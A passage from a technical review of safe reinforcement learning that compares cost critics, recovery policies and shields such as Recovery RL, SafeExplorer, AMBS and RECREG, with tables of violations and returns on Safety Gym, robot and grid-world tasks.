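| PPO with a PID multiplier | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

ORAC explores optimistically but doesn't limit the predicted cost of exploration. COX-Q had the fewest collisions in tests, while CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training, both in total and in each scenario. With only one seed, the small differences may be due to chance.

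No method came close to meeting the cost limit. An unsafe event has a cost of 10, so a limit of 0.01 allows one event per 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had 132 collisions in 6,000 episodes, or 22 per 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues compare ALGD with CAL, three other Lagrangian methods and a method that restricts the agent to an estimated safe set. ALGD's final cost was within the limit on every task, and its rewards were competitive. Its costs during training were generally lower and steadier than the baselines', but again the paper shows these costs only in plots.

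Liu and colleagues added SGPC to two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3, and compared the results with Lagrangian and PID versions of both. They also included CVPO, an off-policy method that updates the policy by solving a convex problem, and the on-policy methods CPO and CUP. Both SGPC agents had an average final cost below 25 on all eight tasks. Some of the results with SAC were:

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: cost | SAC with SGPC: reward | SAC with SGPC: cost |
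|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 20.6 | 21.3 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| Car Goal | 34.8 | 25.9 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| Point Button | 32.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 14.4 |
| Ant, speed limit | 1,331 | 22.1 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 3,322 | 195.3 | 2,658 | 0.0 |

With TD3, SGPC raised the half-cheetah's cost from 9.9 to 15.6, which was still within the limit. These figures come from 500 test episodes after training. Liu and colleagues plot test cost over training but don't count the violations that occurred while the agent collected data.

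### Does less bias mean fewer violations?

Only Gao et al. and Li et al. measured bias directly. In the MICE experiments, the estimates started closer to the true cost than the baselines' estimates did and approached it over time. In the COX-Q navigation experiments, the bias converged to zero, while the baselines' critics were either too pessimistic or unstable. In both, the agent with the smaller bias also kept to its limit better, but it differed from the baselines in other ways too.

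Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test, giving the PID Lagrangian method two cost critics and using the higher estimate. TD3 does the reverse for reward, using the lower of two estimates. On Point Goal and Car Goal, the change reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. MICE had a smaller remaining bias and kept to the cost limit better. This fits the idea that bias causes violations, but MICE also gives the agent an extra warning near places where it has previously been unsafe, which could reduce violations even if the critic were already accurate.

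The theory behind MICE points to the same difficulty. Its bound on the cost of the next policy is

cost ≤ d − I + error term

where I is the expected discounted total of the weighted bonuses and the error term has the same form as in CPO's bound. The bonus therefore works like a cost limit that is lower by I. Gao and colleagues ran MICE with limits of 0, 15 and 25, but the comparison that would help most is with a baseline whose limit is lower by the same amount.

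Another of their tests shows that higher estimates alone aren't enough. When they replaced the bonus with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agent earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises the estimated danger of every state by the same amount, so it doesn't help the agent tell a hazard from open ground. Which states are corrected most seems to matter more than the average size of the correction.

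Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of critics from 1 to 16 on two navigation tasks, and found that with more critics ALGD had higher rewards and lower costs in both training and tests. They attribute this to more accurate and less variable estimates, but they don't report the bias for each number of critics, so steadier training may explain part of the improvement. The ensemble doesn't explain ALGD's advantage over SAC-Lagrangian and CAL, which also had six cost critics.

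Violations can also fall a great deal without any change in the critic. In the driving tasks, Li and colleagues gave ORAC the same type of critic as COX-Q to show the effect of exploration, and COX-Q had 57% fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC. Exploration also clearly affected training cost on the speed-limit tasks.

On the navigation tasks, however, changing the exploration made almost no difference. The directions that improved reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps, so COX-Q and ORAC explored in nearly the same way. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. Their curves show underestimation and violations together early on, but too little training could cause both.

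SGPC provides further evidence that the policy update matters in its own right. When Liu and colleagues removed the pull towards safer actions but kept the rest of the method, including the critic's target, the final cost on Point Goal rose from 12.6 to 20.0 with SAC and from 9.6 to 26.1 with TD3. They didn't test SGPC without the offset, so it's unclear whether correcting the average bias helped.

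### When the correction is too strong

As with CSC's filter, an agent that overestimates the danger of an action avoids it and rarely discovers the mistake. One advantage, Gao and colleagues note, is that overestimates spread less through the recursion, since the policy rarely takes those actions. But the agent may give up reward without becoming safer.

Li and colleagues had to weaken two corrections for this reason. COX-Q discards no low predictions in the navigation tasks, because discarding too many could hold back learning there. CAL originally trained its networks 20 times per environment step, with a cost that varied continuously. With costs of only 0 or 1, that much training quickly made the policy too cautious and lowered its reward, so Li and colleagues trained CAL once per step. Their tables therefore show results for a milder version of CAL than the original.

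The squared penalty in ALGD can also be too strong. Cheng and colleagues found that a weight between 0.5 and 2 worked best. With a much larger weight, the policy concentrated on a very narrow set of actions, explored less and performed worse. In CAP, a κ that is too large also discourages exploration and can make training unstable, so Ma and colleagues adjust it continually.

SGPC sometimes reduced reward only modestly. On Car Goal and Point Button, the SAC version's reward was about a tenth lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, and its cost was only a little over half the limit. With TD3, the hopper's final cost fell from 72.9 to 0.7, but its reward fell by a quarter.

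## Does a separate recovery policy beat a penalty?

In the original experiments, an agent with a recovery policy had far more successes per violation than agents that used the same safety critic for a penalty. In later comparisons, recovery policies usually did better on manipulation tasks and worse on most others. Much of their advantage depends on failures that happened before the count of violations began.

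In this section, a violation means a failed episode, except in one comparison that counts unsafe steps and another that counts the times a robot needs help.

### Two policies and a switch

A Lagrangian method trains one policy to both earn reward and avoid danger. Recovery RL instead trains a task policy that learns only from reward and a separate recovery policy that learns only to reduce danger.

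Before the agent starts on the task, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the safety critic and the recovery policy on recorded steps that include violations but don't have to show how to do the task. During task training, the task policy proposes an action at each step and the critic estimates its danger. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. Both policies and the critic keep learning from the results.

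The critic learns from the behaviour of the two policies together, so a position close to a wall can count as safe if the recovery policy usually gets the agent out of it.

The recovery policy takes over only shortly before a failure. If a failure is certain and k steps away, the critic's estimate is γᵏ. In the maze task, γ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15, so the recovery policy takes over two steps before a certain crash (0.5² is 0.25, but 0.5³ is 0.125). Across all the tasks, the warning ranges from two to eight steps. A higher γ would give an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too high, the critic also gives high estimates to states far from failure, so its estimates hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

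The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version is a neural network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated danger. This makes it especially vulnerable to underestimates of danger, so Recovery RL trains two critics and uses the higher estimate.

The model-based version learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It samples 400 possible sequences of actions, refines the best of them over several rounds, and looks for the sequence with the lowest value of

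Q(s₀,a₀) + Q(s₁,a₁) + … + Q(s_H,a_H)

where s₀ is the present state, the later states are predictions, and H is between 5 and 15 steps. A single estimate that is too low has less influence on this sum than on the choice of one action.

### Why the task policy learns from its own proposals

Suppose the task policy proposes to drive forward at the edge of a drop, and the recovery policy reverses instead, leaving the agent further from its goal. If the program stored the reversing action with this result, the task policy would learn what reversing does but nothing about driving forward, and it might keep proposing that.

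Recovery RL therefore stores the step twice. The critic and the recovery policy receive the action the agent took. The task policy receives the same outcome labelled with the action it proposed, so it learns that driving forward at the edge moves the agent backwards and wastes time.

As a side effect of this relabelling, the task policy learns to avoid a dangerous proposal only if the recovery that follows lowers its reward. If the recovery policy moves the agent towards the goal, the task policy learns to favour the dangerous proposal. The recovery policy therefore has to stay in place after training, whereas a Lagrangian method is meant to produce a single policy that is safe by itself.

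The task policy also has to learn in a changing environment, because each update to the critic changes when the recovery policy takes over. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave a formal guarantee for this case to future work.

### The original comparison

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran six simulated tasks with 10 seeds each. In two of them, a point-like robot moves past obstacles to a goal. Two others are mazes, and the agent sees one of them only as images. In the last two, a gripper has to lift a red block from among others without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more, and in one of these a second arm sweeps back and forth through the workspace.

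Four baselines share the pretrained critic: ordinary Lagrangian relaxation, SQRL, risk-sensitive policy optimization (RSPO) and reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO). RSPO starts with a large penalty weight and lowers it to zero over training. RCPO subtracts the weighted danger estimate from the reward. The fixed-penalty and unconstrained agents do not use the critic. Every method trains its task policy with the same off-policy algorithm, SAC.

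Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Both versions beat all the baselines on the navigation tasks and mazes, but only the model-based version did on the two block tasks. On the simpler block task, the model-based version had the most successes and the fewest violations. On the other tasks, another method sometimes had fewer violations than Recovery RL, but it also had fewer successes.

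The ratio doesn't show the number of violations, so a twentyfold advantage could mean 19 fewer violations or thousands fewer. The formula adds 1 to the counts of successes and violations before dividing. With 400 successes, the ratio is 401 if there are no violations and about 20 if there are 19. The paper plots the violation counts but doesn't list them.

In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot guided by an overhead camera had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method. However, each method had only three runs, and Recovery RL was compared only with Lagrangian relaxation and the unconstrained agent.

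The shared critic makes this a better test than most, but the methods still differed in other ways. The recovery policy also learned from the recorded violations, and the model-based version used them to learn how the environment behaves, whereas the penalty methods used them only through the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues also chose γ and the threshold to suit Recovery RL before they tuned the penalties.

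The comparison between the two versions has a similar problem. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that model-based recovery did better on the block tasks because it copes better with errors in the critic. But its settings also gave it earlier warning of an inevitable failure, six steps instead of four on the simpler task and eight instead of six on the other, which could also explain the result.

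### Did the critic fail, or the recovery policy?

For each task, Thananjeyan and colleagues report how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image maze | 72% | 58% |
| Block task | 95% | 98% |
| Block task with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not run |

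In the simpler block task, the critic almost always flagged the danger and the block fell anyway. The recovery policy may have acted badly, or the critic may have flagged the danger too late for any policy to prevent the fall. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time, so a better recovery policy would have made no difference.

The paper describes the high percentages as encouraging because an agent that detects danger but can't escape could call a human supervisor. The supervisor would have to react within a few steps, though, and on the surgical robot the agent would not have called anyone.

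The experiments that removed parts of the method were all on the simpler block task. Without any pretraining on the recorded violations, the agent did much worse. When the critic and the recovery policy were pretrained but stopped learning once the task began, performance fell much less, so they had already learned most of what the task required from the recordings. Without relabelling, the agent rarely lifted the block at all, which fits the argument that the task policy must learn from the outcomes of its own proposed actions.

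### Violations before the count began

The recorded violations really happened, either in the simulator or on the robot. For the navigation tasks, the mazes and the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly placed the agent somewhere at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise near it to make toppling more likely. The paper's supplement lists the results:

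| Task | Recorded steps | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Image maze | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Block task | 20,000 | 363 |
| Block task with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

The six simulated tasks have 7,121 such steps in total, and none of them appears in the violation counts for training. If every recorded attempt stopped at its first violation, each step is a separate failure.

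This distorts the comparison with the fixed penalty and the unconstrained agent, which could learn about dangers only during training, but not the comparison with Lagrangian relaxation, SQRL, RSPO or RCPO, which had the same recordings. On the simpler block task, Recovery RL reduced total violations relative to the fixed penalty and the unconstrained agent only if it had over 363 fewer during training.

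It can make sense to accept some failures before training, because people can stage them at low speed and under supervision, and can reuse one set of recordings for many training runs. Recovery RL may also need far fewer recorded failures than it was given. On the simpler block task, it still did well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If the proportion of violations stayed the same, about 18 of those 1,000 steps would be violations. With fewer than 1,000 steps, its performance dropped significantly.

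Recovery RL moved some violations to an earlier, more controlled phase and probably avoided others. The experiment without pretraining suggests that it can't avoid violations unless some occur in that earlier phase.

### A penalty that looks ahead

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, gave the penalty a different advantage, namely a model that predicts the next few steps. Their method is SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimization). It treats a violation as a trap in which the agent receives a reward of −C at every step for ever, and it calculates how large C has to be:

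C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. H is the longest possible time between the point of no return and the violation.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and H is 10. The per-step penalty C then has to be greater than about 0.106. An agent past the point of no return can collect at most 9.6 in discounted reward over 10 steps, and a penalty of 0.106 on every later step cancels all of it. An agent that stays safe can't end up below 0, so any larger C makes safety the better choice. This means C can be calculated, unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, which has to be guessed. But the proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the model's predictions always include the true next state.

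SMBPO trains several models and lets the agent practise on simulated runs of 10 steps. Violations in these runs do no harm, so the agent can learn about many dangers without meeting them. The theory uses the worst of the models' predictions, but Thomas and colleagues used the average because the worst case seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore.

Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with four methods from the Recovery RL codebase: the model-free version of Recovery RL, SQRL, RCPO and Lagrangian relaxation. The tasks were four simulated walking or running robots (a hopper, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid), with five seeds each. An episode ends if the robot falls over or, for the half-cheetah, if its head touches the ground. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have rewarded safety indirectly.

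SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of the model-free methods with far fewer violations. Thomas and colleagues plot the violation counts and discuss the model-free methods as a group, so they don't rank Recovery RL against the Lagrangian penalty. But their results show that a penalty can beat a recovery policy if the penalised agent can predict far enough ahead.

The recovery policy, by contrast, had very little time to act. Thomas and colleagues tuned γ and the threshold, but even the most cautious combination they tried gives only four steps' warning of a certain fall. The settings they chose give three steps for the ant, two for the hopper and the half-cheetah, and one for the humanoid. One step is probably too few to prevent the humanoid's fall. They also left out the model-based version of the recovery policy, which had done better on the harder tasks in the original paper.

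SMBPO also had more information. Its designer has to supply a rule that recognises unsafe states, so that the program can check simulated states. Recovery RL needs only a signal when a violation occurs.

### Five methods in one codebase

The Lagrangian penalty came out ahead in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared five safety methods, all built on the off-policy algorithm TD3, on six tasks with five seeds each. One task is an adaptation of Safety Gym's Goal with the Point robot and eight hazards.

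The methods include Recovery RL and an off-policy Lagrangian method with a single multiplier. FAC (feasible actor-critic) replaces that multiplier with a neural network that outputs one for each state, so the penalty can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. Safety Layer and USL are the two action-correcting methods that GUARD also includes. Safety Layer looks only one step ahead. USL, which Zhang and colleagues designed, combines repeated corrections with a penalty during training.

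The table gives the percentage of all training steps that were unsafe:

| Task | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | Safety Layer | TD3, no safety method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 8.3 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 62.6 |
| Pole balancing | 16.6 | 9.1 | 2.1 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Drone on a circular path | 25.1 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 39.4 | 42.2 |
| Safety Gym Goal | 6.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 12.8 |
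| Robot arm pushing a cube | 6.2 | 10.4 | 4.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Driving | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

The Lagrangian method was clearly safer than Recovery RL on four of the six tasks. On the other two, the ant and the robot arm, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Recovery RL did not make up for this with higher reward on Safety Gym Goal, where the returns were almost identical (12.2 and 12.3). Its only clear advantage was on the robot arm, where its final policy was unsafe in 0.7% of steps, compared with 6.3% for the Lagrangian method.

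This result contradicts the original ranking, in which Recovery RL beat Lagrangian relaxation on every task. But Zhang and colleagues changed several things that affect Recovery RL. They gave it no recorded violations to pretrain on, so its critic learned during the first fifth of training, while the agent acted without the critic's protection. The original experiments had already shown that Recovery RL does much worse without pretraining.

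They also let episodes continue after a violation but kept the original recursion, which treats a violation as the end of the episode. Deep inside a hazard, every action leads to another unsafe step, so the recursion gives every action a value of 1. The critic's values then can't be used to find the quickest way out, which is what a recovery policy needs most at that point.

Zhang and colleagues also used a very different threshold, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1 on every task. The recovery policy can therefore take over up to 229 steps before a violation that is certain to happen, compared with two to eight steps in the original. That probably puts it in control much of the time, which would fit their general criticism that recovery policies tend to be too cautious and that agents can get stuck at the edge of the safe region when the two policies push them in opposite directions. However,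 they attribute the results themselves mainly to errors in the critic.

Their aim also differed from Recovery RL's. They wanted a final policy with no unsafe steps and did not try to rule out violations during training.

FAC had the lowest percentage of any method in the table on every task, which suggests that a penalty works better if it depends on the state. But its return on Safety Gym Goal was about a fifth lower than the Lagrangian method's, and its results depend strongly on how fast the multiplier network learns. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* later tested the same idea with SAC on Safety Gym navigation tasks and reported pronounced oscillations, and too much caution on the harder Button tasks.

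USL did as well as FAC on the driving task and better on the ant, pole, drone and robot-arm tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran its two parts separately, which makes it the most direct comparison of a penalty with a correction in this group. The percentages of unsafe steps in training were:

| Version of USL | Ant with speed limit | Drone on a circular path |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 62.6 | 42.2 |
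| Correction only | 13.3 | 18.2 |
| Penalty only | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Both | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The penalty alone prevented more violations than the correction alone, but the two together did best. A correction starts from the action the policy proposes, so if the policy has learned to run at full speed, 20 small adjustments may not slow it down enough. A recovery policy avoids this weakness because it can replace the proposed action entirely. But as with a correction, the task policy never learns to avoid violations itself.

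### Manipulation and locomotion in 2026

Two newer comparisons use manipulation and locomotion tasks instead of Safety-Gymnasium. *RECREG* (2026) reports that a recovery-based shield had fewer violations but lower returns than an augmented Lagrangian method on three Safety Gym Goal tasks.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested robot arms on two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack and putting a nut on a peg, with five seeds each. They also trained a real arm, in three three-hour sessions, to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. An unsafe event is one that would require somebody to step in, such as a dropped nut.

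One of their baselines uses an ordinary safety critic to decide when a recovery policy should take over. They label it SQRL, but the design is much closer to Recovery RL. The unsafe events during training were:

| Method | Block | Nut | USB (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety method | 298 | 467 | 49 |
| SAC with a constraint penalty | 281 | 410 | 37 |
| Recovery policy with ordinary critic | 220 | 358 | 35 |
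| SEVI | 154 | 310 | 15 |

The recovery policy had 22% fewer unsafe events than the penalty on the block task and 13% fewer on the nut task, with higher success rates on both. On the real robot, the two were practically equal in unsafe events and success. Unlike the penalty, the recovery policy learned with the help of 150 to 200 demonstrations per task in which a person steered the arm away from trouble.

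SEVI uses the same recovery policy but also hands over control when its critic is uncertain. This cut unsafe events by a further 13% to 57%. When Shithil and Liu removed only the uncertainty test, the benefit disappeared. A switch that depends only on estimated danger will not act in unfamiliar states where the critic's estimate is too low.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO-Lagrangian and CPO with a version of Recovery RL that has no learned critic, counting falls by three simulated robots with 10 seeds each. In this version, the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's height or tilt leaves a region the designer defined. The recovery policy learned to stabilise the robot beforehand and did not change during training.

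| Falls | Half-cheetah | Ant | Go1 (four-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety method | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| Recovery RL without critic | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Pretraining the recovery policy | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |

The last row shows the falls that occurred while the recovery policy was learning, which the rows above omit. Excluding those falls, PPO-Lagrangian was far safer than the Recovery RL version on the half-cheetah and the ant, but far less safe on Go1. On the ant, the Recovery RL version fell more often than PPO with no safety method. The ant's recovery policy was unreliable, and an agent that depends on such a policy can keep returning to states from which the policy fails to recover.

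Relabelling may have made matters worse. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that it suits the off-policy learning used in the original method but biases an on-policy method like PPO. Their version also switches to the recovery policy based on the robot's state, not the proposed action. Outside the safe region, every proposal leads to the same recovery action, so the task policy can't learn from relabelling which proposals to avoid there.

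SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the task policy's ordinary update. Instead, the task policy learns to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. In the paper that proposed SafeExplorer, this made the ant's task policy much safer on its own. With the recovery policy switched off after training, the ant fell 90 times in the evaluation, compared with 939 times for plain PPO.

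If all the pretraining falls are counted toward a single training run, SafeExplorer has 18,589 falls on the ant, about five times as many as PPO-Lagrangian. On the half-cheetah it has 183, compared with 9. Go1 is the only robot on which SafeExplorer still has fewer falls, with 6,299 compared with 12,859. However, it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all three robots, and later runs can reuse the recovery policy. On the ant, seven runs would have to share that policy before SafeExplorer had fewer falls per run than PPO-Lagrangian.

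## How do learned critics compare with shields?

A shield can block a dangerous action before the agent has tried it, but only if somebody supplies a correct model of the environment. Shields that learn their own model first need data from failures, as critics do, and many of them contain a safety critic. On Safety Gym, agents with learned shields had fewer violations than agents trained with a Lagrangian penalty that used the same kind of model, but they also earned less reward.

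A violation here means an unsafe step in Safety Gym and Atari, and an episode that breaks the safety rule in the grid worlds.

### What a classical shield forbids in advance

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shields need a safety rule and an abstract model before training starts. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a car that must not collide and must stop at red lights. The model covers only the part of the environment that matters for safety and lists the states that each action may lead to.

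Consider a grid of ten cells. A robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. On the conveyor belt, the robot travels one cell to the right at every step, whatever it does:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Floor | Floor | Floor | Floor | Floor |
| B | Floor | Belt | Belt | Belt | Pit |

The rule is never to enter the pit. The program that builds the shield marks the pit as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any cell from which every move leads to a marked cell. This adds B4, then B3, then B2, and stops there because every other cell has at least one safe move. Before the robot takes its first step, the shield forbids the five moves that lead from the remaining cells onto the belt or into the pit (down from A2, A3, A4 and A5, and right from B1).

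A safety critic starts without this information. Suppose it is a table with a separate value for each cell and move, all initially 0. If the robot steps down from A2, it rides the belt into the pit, and with γ = 0.9 that move eventually gets a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. But the move down from A3 still has a value of 0, because the robot has never tried it. The critic needs five falls to learn about all five moves. A neural network could generalise from fewer, though not always correctly.

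When the rule allows no failures, a classical shield guarantees that the agent never reaches a bad state and that the shield never blocks an agent that already obeys the rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls these guarantees safety and maximal permissiveness. Both depend on the model. If the engineer left the belt out of it, the shield would block only moves straight into the pit. The robot could then ride the belt into the pit repeatedly, because a fixed shield, unlike a critic, would not learn from the first fall.

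Random outcomes are another difficulty for shields. Heck and colleagues point out that a classical shield blocks any action that could lead to failure, however small the probability, and this may rule out most actions. For example, if the robot has a 1% chance of slipping down one cell at every step in the top row, no cell above the belt or the pit is completely safe, so the shield confines the robot to A1 and B1.

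### Simulating the future in a learned model

Safety Gym doesn't come with an abstract model. Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) learns a model instead. The designer supplies only labels that show whether a state breaks the rule.

AMBS uses DreamerV3, a learning algorithm with a "world model", a neural network that compresses the agent's observations into a compact state and predicts how that state will change. AMBS trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to reduce cost. Before each real step, it simulates many futures that begin with the task policy's proposed action and continue with that policy. If enough of these futures are free of violations, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

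The method therefore resembles Recovery RL, except that most of the danger estimate comes from simulation. Errors in the model build up over long simulations, so the program simulates a limited number of steps and still uses a safety critic to estimate the cost after that. In the Safety Gym experiments, it simulated 15 steps and used the critic to extend the look-ahead to 30. Unlike Recovery RL, it took the lower of two critics' estimates, which probably increases the underestimation bias.

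### How many simulations are enough?

The share of safe futures is only an estimate of the true probability. With a perfect model, the estimate is within ε of the truth, with a confidence of 1 − δ, if the number of simulated futures m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With a learned model, the requirement is four times as large:

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

The proof reserves half the permitted error for mistakes in the model, so the sampling error has to be half as large, which takes four times as many samples.

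In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) prove this bound for environments like Safety Gym and test the method there. They set ε to 0.09 and δ to 0.01, which requires 328 simulated futures with a perfect model and 1,309 with a learned one. They simulated 512. With a learned model, 512 futures guarantee only that the error is below 0.144, which is more than the shield's 10% limit on the risk of a violation.

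The bound also assumes that the model is very accurate in every state. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities, must be at most ε²/(2n²), where n is the number of steps ahead. For 30 steps, the predicted probability of any event at the next step can be off by no more than 0.15 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this assumption is strong and may hold only after the agent has explored the whole environment. They suggest that accuracy may matter only in states relevant to safety, but a cautious agent has little data about the most dangerous of these states.

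For small environments, Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how much experience would make the model accurate enough. With the same settings, the robot in the ten-cell grid would have to try every move the policy has a non-negligible chance of choosing, about 100 million times per move in each cell. If those include moves onto the belt, the robot would have to fall into the pit many millions of times before the guarantee applied.

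Even then, the guarantee covers only one check. It permits a 10% chance of a violation over the next 30 steps, and a 1,000-step episode contains 33 such stretches. In practice the shield is stricter, because it allows an action only if at least 99% of the simulated futures are safe. With 512 futures, the backup policy takes over if six or more are unsafe.

### AMBS on Safety Gym

Goodall and Belardinelli used three Safety Gym tasks, with camera images as observations and five seeds per task. The original version of AMBS had very uneven returns. They suspect that the task policy kept heading for hazards while the backup policy kept braking, so they added a penalty for predicted cost to the task policy's training. The version they tested therefore combines a shield with a penalty.

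The constrained baseline was also built on DreamerV3. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual one, and it closely resembles an earlier method, SafeDreamer. The results for AMBS with its simplest penalty were:

| Task | Steps | AMBS: return | AMBS: violations | Lagrangian: return | Lagrangian: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | 1 million | 17.3 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 24,996 |
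| Point Goal, level 2 | 1.5 million | 10.6 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 52,157 |
| Car Goal, level 1 | 1 million | 8.9 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 28,639 |

AMBS had 43% to 63% fewer violations over all of training, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on any task. Its return was lower on all three tasks, but the difference was clear only on Point Goal at level 2. On the easiest task, it still had about nine unsafe steps per episode.

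The baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. Its limit was a discounted cost of 1, or roughly three unsafe steps per episode if evenly spread, but it averaged 25 or more on every task. A better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also didn't include an agent with AMBS's fixed penalty and no shield, so they don't show how much the shield contributed.

In longer runs of 10 million steps on Point Goal at level 1, the three versions of AMBS had 17,000 to 19,000 violations, compared with about 46,000 for the baseline. Judging by the shorter runs, about half or more of AMBS's violations came in the first tenth of training, when the shield had little experience to learn from. The version with the simplest penalty became unstable in the long runs. The other two, which also reduce the weight of rewards from unsafe behaviour, were more stable.

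### A shield with three levels of knowledge

*RECREG* combines a shield with a backup policy for recovery. Unlike AMBS, it estimates how likely a failure is if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. Suppose the robot in the grid is at A3, and its task policy tends to step down at A4. AMBS may block the move to A4, because its simulation continues with the task policy and the robot falls. RECREG allows the move, because the backup policy could still turn the robot round, and blocks only the step down.

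RECREG also changes what the task policy learns from a blocked action. Recovery RL can end up rewarding the policy for proposing a dangerous action, but RECREG gives every blocked action a value of 0. As long as rewards are never negative, a blocked action can't have a higher value than a safe one.

To limit failures over a whole episode, the designer divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. With a limit of 5% and 400 steps, an equal split gives each step 0.0125%. If every check is correct and the backup policy is safe enough at the start, the probability of failure during the episode stays within the limit.

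The method comes in three versions. One receives the true transition probabilities, another estimates them by counting, and the third learns a safety critic for the backup policy. This makes it possible to see what prior knowledge is worth. In a small version of Pacman, where the limit was a violation in 1% of episodes, the results were:

| Source of the danger estimate | Episodes with a violation | Return (at most 1) |
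|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.3% | 0.995 |
| Probabilities estimated by counting | 1.6% | 0.063 |
| Learned safety critic | 10.6% | 0.912 |

Only the shield with the true model met the limit, and it also earned the most reward.

The paper compares the versions without a supplied model with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO in small grid worlds, with 10 seeds each. The table shows the share of safe episodes at the end of training, with the return in brackets:

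| Environment | Required | RECREG with a critic | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Crossing | 95% | 99.8% (0.998) | 95.9% (0.000) | 93.9% (0.000) | 98.2% (0.000) |
| Bridge Crossing V2 | 99% | 99.5% (0.665) | 97.9% (0.689) | 99.4% (0.495) | 99.3% (0.591) |
| Colour Bomb, rule 2 | 95% | 99.6% (0.935) | 94.5% (1.000) | 96.1% (1.000) | 96.3% (1.000) |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 89.4% (0.912) | 89.1% (0.978) | 89.4% (0.981) | 97.3% (0.485) |

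RECREG met the requirement more reliably than PPO-Lagrangian, but it had a consistent advantage over TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO only in Bridge Crossing, where the three constrained methods never reached the goal. This advantage may come more from the learning algorithm than from the shield, because Q-learning with a fixed penalty matched RECREG on safety and return. These figures cover only the last 100 episodes, so they don't measure violations earlier in training.

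There are fewer direct comparisons between shields and critic-based methods. *RECREG* includes Recovery RL among its baselines in the grid worlds and criticises it as too conservative, but its tables omit Recovery RL's scores. Anderson and colleagues compared a shield, SPICE, with CSC, and the results were mixed.

### How much does the world model contribute?

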